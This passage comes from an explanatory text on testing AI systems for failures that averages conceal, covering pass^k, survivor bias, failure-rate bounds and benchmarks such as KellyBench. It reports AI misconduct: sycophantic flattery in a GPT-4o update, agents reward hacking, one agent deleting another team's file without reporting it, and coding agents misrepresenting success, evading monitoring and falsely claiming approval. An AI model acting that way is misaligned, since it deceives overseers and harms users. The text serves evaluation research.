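In the example, an $\alpha_{\min}$ of 40% lets the adversary put all the weight on group B. The robust loss then equals the loss of whichever group is worse off, and it is lowest at a setting of 0. At that setting both groups have a loss of 1, so about 37% of each group stays and B remains at 40% of users.

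After five rounds, protecting group B leaves the system with 631 users from B instead of 437, but only 1,578 users in total instead of 2,469, and makes the loss for group A eight times as high. A company that cares only about growth would prefer the ordinary average.

The robust loss had a much smaller downside in an experiment with text autocompletion. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple language models on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English mixed in various proportions. They asked crowdworkers to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects with the model's help, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using the system. They then used 1,000 such responses to simulate many rounds of use. For the African-American English group, the robust loss raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to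 85%. The other group's figures fell only slightly. If those shares held from round to round, the minority would settle at twice as many users, because the share leaving each round would be half as large.

But nobody left during this experiment, and the crowdworkers were retyping other people's tweets, not writing in their own dialect. Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so part of the benefit may have come from a mismatch between the training loss and what people wanted.

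Like other objectives that emphasise the worst scores, a robust loss is sensitive to errors and corrupted data, as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge. It also would not have helped in the therapy experiment, because the gameable users rated harmful replies highly.

### Asking only those who stayed

Departures also distort satisfaction surveys. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 120 of the dissatisfied users then stop using the product. A survey of the remaining 880 will find a satisfaction rate of 68%, rather than the true 60%, because it omits the people with the worst experience.

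These percentages come from an illustration in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study of a voice assistant by researchers at Apple. The illustration assumes that dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. To measure the real effect, the researchers had human reviewers judge one interaction from each of about 14,000 users, then compared similar users who had received helpful and unhelpful responses. An unhelpful response made people less likely to return, but the gap peaked at 3.2 points after about a day and was no longer significant after about a week. With a gap of 3.2 points, a true rate of 60% would appear as 60.8%. The bias from one bad answer is therefore small, though people who get many bad answers may leave at a much higher rate.

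Xiu and colleagues found a further bias in what people ask. In their first month, new users phrased requests in more complex or unusual ways than existing users, with about 30% higher perplexity. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to respond unhelpfully to such requests. Some new users gave up, and others learned to stick to simple requests. The assistant will therefore do well in tests on logged requests partly because people have stopped asking for things it cannot do. Xiu and colleagues recommend surveying former users as well as active ones, and including more of the unusual requests in tests.

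### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it started to restore the previous version.

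OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model looked good in standard evaluations and in an *A/B test*, in which the company checked ratings and usage among a small number of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive response.

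The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to get more of them will do well in a test that counts them. The ratings also reflect a user's immediate reaction, not what happens to that user later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, acknowledges that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

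The episode is only partly comparable to the therapy experiment. The new version was noticeably sycophantic in general, and OpenAI does not report that the model singled out vulnerable people. The company also changed several things at once, so it cannot say how much the ratings contributed. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

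### Small shares of a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, according to 문's Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from the Chinese outlet DoNews. The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025.

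| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, October 2025 | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The numbers are also very sensitive to detection errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.03% of users for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 240,000 of the 560,000 people. The figures measure distress but don't show how much of it ChatGPT caused, since many of these people would have been unwell anyway. Lawsuits may clarify what happened in individual cases. A court has combined some of them into a single proceeding in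 California, according to an update from OpenAI.

The result also depends on whether the company averages over messages or users. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users, so the problem will seem seven times rarer to a developer who looks only at messages.

A developer also can't tell from a weekly share how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for a year would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The true total must be somewhere in between, and the developer would have to follow individual users over time to find it.

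OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 made undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations 65% less frequent in actual use. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, 92% of the new version's responses met the company's own standards, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for a good response is not perfectly clear.

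Some dangers become visible only across several of one person's conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request may look harmless without knowledge of what the same user wrote earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. A separate model now writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell how many dangerous responses remain.

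## Testing for what an average score conceals

Developers can find many of these problems before release if they keep the results of every run and don't immediately reduce them to one score. A test of a finished system has six steps.

1. Fix the version of the system, and define in advance what counts as a failure and what counts as ruin.
2. Run every task several times from the same clean start, and keep a record of each run.
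3. Next to the mean, report the median, a low quantile such as the 5th percentile, and the share of runs that end in ruin. If there are only a few runs, list them all.
4. Calculate the same figures for each kind of task and each group of users, and report the worst group.
5. Convert the failure rate per run into a risk per user.
6. Work out how common a failure could be even though the test did not find it.

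Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, explain that evidence about reliability holds only for the configuration that produced it, so a new prompt or tool can invalidate an old test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the budget and length of each run as well as the model, prompts, tools and memory. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether a score rose because the agent improved or because it had more time.

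As in max-min training, a group may get the lowest measured score only by chance. To avoid a false alarm, the tester can use half of the runs to find the worst group and the other half to measure how badly it does.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a refund correctly on Monday may get the same request wrong on Tuesday. To measure this, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. If the agent's chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$ and there are $M$ tasks, then

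$$\text{pass}^k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^{\,k},\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works, but pass^k is a better fit for a customer-service agent because each of its attempts changes a real booking or bank account.

Two agents can both succeed in 90% of attempts in different ways. An erratic agent succeeds nine times out of ten on every task, while a patchy agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

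| | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Success within two attempts | 99% | 90% |
| Tasks it can never do | none | 10% |

The patchy agent is more reliable for people whose tasks it can do. But people who need the other tasks never get help, however often they try, whereas the erratic agent would help 99% of them within two attempts. If a failed attempt sends money to the wrong account, though, trying again does not recover it. After eight attempts each, 57% of the erratic agent's users would have lost money at least once.

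*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that, for any mean success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. A tester can therefore compare pass^8 with its minimum, the eighth power of the mean. If pass^8 is much higher, the failures are concentrated on certain tasks, and the tester should find out who needs those tasks done.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each task. A model's pass^20 is the share of tasks on which all 20 attempts succeeded. The last column is calculated from the other two.

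| Model | Mean success rate | pass^20 | Mean on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5's mean score is only 9 points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it solves 2.7 times as many tasks without a single failure. Its success rate also varies the most from task to task of the three models. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its chance of solving a task 20 times in a row (pass^20) would be 0.03%. Qwen solved 11% of the tasks every time and never solved another 11%, so its results varied between attempts on the remaining 78%.

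Li and colleagues checked the final state of the database because many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions. A tester who read only an agent's closing message could have mistaken these failures for successes.

With few attempts, pass^k is hard to estimate. The usual formula for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to an agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts and concludes that it has only a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With ten attempts, the formula can only give 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. These values average out correctly over hundreds of tasks, but the result for a single task means very little.

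A low pass^k also does not show that an agent always fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one category of tasks. They solved none of these tasks all three times, but they may have solved some of them twice. The tester needs pass@3 to find out. In another category, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal, so it solved each task either every time or never.

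### Scores for consistency and safety

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, although most of them handled broken tools well.

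Their consistency score for a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. The erratic agent gets 0.64 and the patchy agent gets the maximum of 1, but so would an agent that failed every task every time, so the score is useful only when reported with the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. But their safety score is itself an average:

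$$1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

Suppose a test deducts 1 point from a task's score of 1 for a severe violation and 0.25 for a mild one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks then has the same average score, 0.99, as one that commits a mild violation in 4%. The tester should therefore report the rate of severe violations separately.

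An agent may also fail a task every time because the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A tester who finds a badly served group should check the grading before blaming the agent.

### From a rate per run to a risk per user

If each run fails with probability $q$, and runs are independent, the probability that a user meets at least one failure in $n$ runs is

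$$1-(1-q)^n$$

An agent that fails on 0.8% of its runs has about an 80% chance of failing at least once in 200 runs. Someone who gives it one task every working day reaches 200 runs in less than a year.

This is the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. The test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the check without properly doing the task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

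The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the table come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The figures in the last two columns are calculated on the assumption that runs are independent and tasks are like those in the test.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Risk of at least one cheat in 10 runs | Runs until the risk exceeds 50% |
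|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 87 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99.99% | 1 |

Each rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a particular user's risk may be very different. An agent that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 also has a mean of 0.8%. A user who encounters that one scenario ten times has an 89% chance of at least one cheat, while users who never encounter it face no risk. The tester should publish the rate for each scenario next to the mean.

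Gray Swan's scenarios are artificial, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of sessions, a user's chance of encountering it at least once passes 50% after 35 sessions. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, which ran the study, so other users may see different rates.

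This calculation requires both the number of incidents and the number of hours or tasks that produced them. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents rarely state the second number. Without it, ten incidents may mean a terrible system with a hundred users or an excellent one with a hundred million.

### Runs that affect each other

The formula fails if one agent's mistake makes another's more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat did little to stop others from copying it. A tester who runs agents one at a time will therefore underestimate how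 often they cheat in a team.

Dependence between agents changes how many fail at once, even if the average failure rate stays the same. If 100 independent agents each have a 2% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 87%, and usually only a few do. If they all behave alike, there is a 2% chance that all 100 cheat at once. The expected number of cheaters is two in both cases, but a hundred failures at once could empty a compensation fund.

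The same problem affects systems in which one agent checks another's work. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks and an independent checker misses 5% of those mistakes, 0.25% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the checker misses every mistake and the rate of undetected mistakes stays at 5%. The tester should measure the failure rate of the whole system rather than multiply the rates of its parts.

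### Ruin in a season of football betting

*KellyBench*, the betting test whose reward is the change in log wealth, shows how much the mean of five runs can leave out. In April 2026, the company General Reasoning had five models from that spring bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received decades of match results and bookmakers' odds, and wrote their own programs to predict games. Each model played the season five times.

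| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

All five models lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs lost everything. Gemini's mean return was −66%, but its median was −100% because three of its five runs went bankrupt. Of the other two, one gained 33.7% and one lost 63.6%. Kimi had fewer bankruptcies but a worse mean, because its other three runs also lost most of their money.

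The log reward and the headline table of average returns also treat bankruptcy differently. One bankrupt run makes a model's average log reward minus infinity, so the reward cannot rank GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi. The table counts a bankruptcy as −100%, and Gemini's successful run offsets about a third of one bankruptcy. Claude never went bankrupt, and its average log return corresponds to a loss of about 14%, slightly worse than the 11% in the table.

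It is better to compare models by their median and report the share of bankrupt runs separately than to leave out those runs and average the logarithms of the rest. Leaving them out would produce the same survivor bias as surveying only the users who stayed. The median can include them because a single bankruptcy doesn't make it infinite.

The test also needs a baseline. Agents had to place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet could be tiny. Betting one penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have lost at most 0.5% of the starting £220 (which the table scales up to £100,000), and every model lost more than that on average. A person with two years' experience of modelling football made a 5.1% profit, but that was a single run, and under their own model the chance of a loss was 38%.

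Some of the worst losses had little to do with the agents' stated strategy. In seven of the 25 runs, an agent wrote code to choose its stakes with the Kelly formula but never used it when betting. In one of these runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote a function that could never stake more than a quarter of its money, but a faulty command then bet 98% of the money on a match between Burnley and Luton. A developer who checks only whether an agent has the right objective would miss this kind of failure.

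All 25 runs used the same match results, so further runs would show more about the agents' luck in this season but not how they would do in the next one. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the results do not show what current agents can do.

### Businesses that lose least by selling nothing

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. By December 2026, models from three developers had started 15 businesses, and all of them were losing money.

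| Developer | Profit of each business | Total sales | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | 0 | −$89 | −$64 |
| Anthropic | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | 11 | −$203 | −$134 |
| Google | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | 1 | −$256 | −$273 |

OpenAI's models have the best mean and median, but none of their five businesses had sold anything. Exhibit Volume lost only $18 but had no sales, while Santa Picked Up had four sales and lost $177. So far, models have ranked high mostly by spending little. A model that did nothing would rank first, just as a player who refuses every bet does better than most players in the coin toss.

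Anthropic's mean depends heavily on Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. Without it, the mean would be −$128 instead of −$203, while the median would hardly change. Neither the mean nor the median shows whether a business is about to grow, because new companies often spend money before they earn any. Listing each business's sales next to its profit makes this much clearer than a single score.

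### How many runs a rare failure takes

A test without any failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the rate is $q$, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound for the rate:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be less than 5%.

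| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Risk over 200 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

In *KellyBench*, GPT-5.4 and Claude avoided ruin in all five runs, but that result is compatible with a chance of ruin as high as 45% per run. If one of $n$ runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so one failure in 3,000 runs is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.16%.

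The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 tasks 30 times and sees no failure. The 3,000 clean runs are good evidence of a low average failure rate on those tasks. But if the agent is patchy, repeating the same tasks shows nothing about tasks missing from the test. The sample size for the rule is then 100, and the agent could still fail every time on up to 3% of tasks.

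Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. For $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac1M\Big(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\Big)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success rate between tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the erratic agent and 3 points for the patchy one. A hundred attempts per task would reduce the first figure to 0.3 points but leave the second at 3. The tester has to add new tasks to learn more about the patchy agent.

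### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers who cannot do millions of runs can deliberately make failures more common. Pan and colleagues compare this to *accelerated testing* of machines, in which engineers use heat or heavy loads to cause faults early. For an AI agent, testers can use hostile inputs, inject errors or increase the workload.

To turn the result into a failure rate for ordinary use, the tester must know how often the difficult conditions occur. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails on 5 of 100 such requests. It then fails this way on about one in 200,000 requests in ordinary use. Random testing would need about 600,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure.

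The estimate is still rough. Five failures in 100 attempts are compatible with a failure rate between 1.6% and 11%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from one in 610,000 to one in 89,000. The estimate would be further off if the dangerous requests were more common than the tester thought, and it leaves out every kind of failure the tester did not think to provoke.

A tester can also extrapolate from repeated attempts, for example by using ten attempts per task to predict pass^100. With $n$ attempts per task, the tester can estimate pass^k directly for $k$ up to $n$, but estimates for larger $k$ depend partly on an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. With only one attempt per task, the erratic and patchy agents produce the same kind of data, and no amount of it can show whether pass^8 is 43% or 90%.

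*KellyBench* uses a third method, *resampling*, to estimate how Claude Opus 4.6 might do in other seasons. It picks one of the five runs and builds a new season from daily results drawn at random from that run. About a third of the 50,000 seasons simulated this way ended in profit. This gives a fair idea of ordinary variation, but resampling can only recombine days that have already happened. Claude never lost everything in a single day, so no simulated season could include such a day. The forecast would miss a faulty command like the one that staked 98% of Kimi's money unless a similar error had already occurred in one of Claude's runs.
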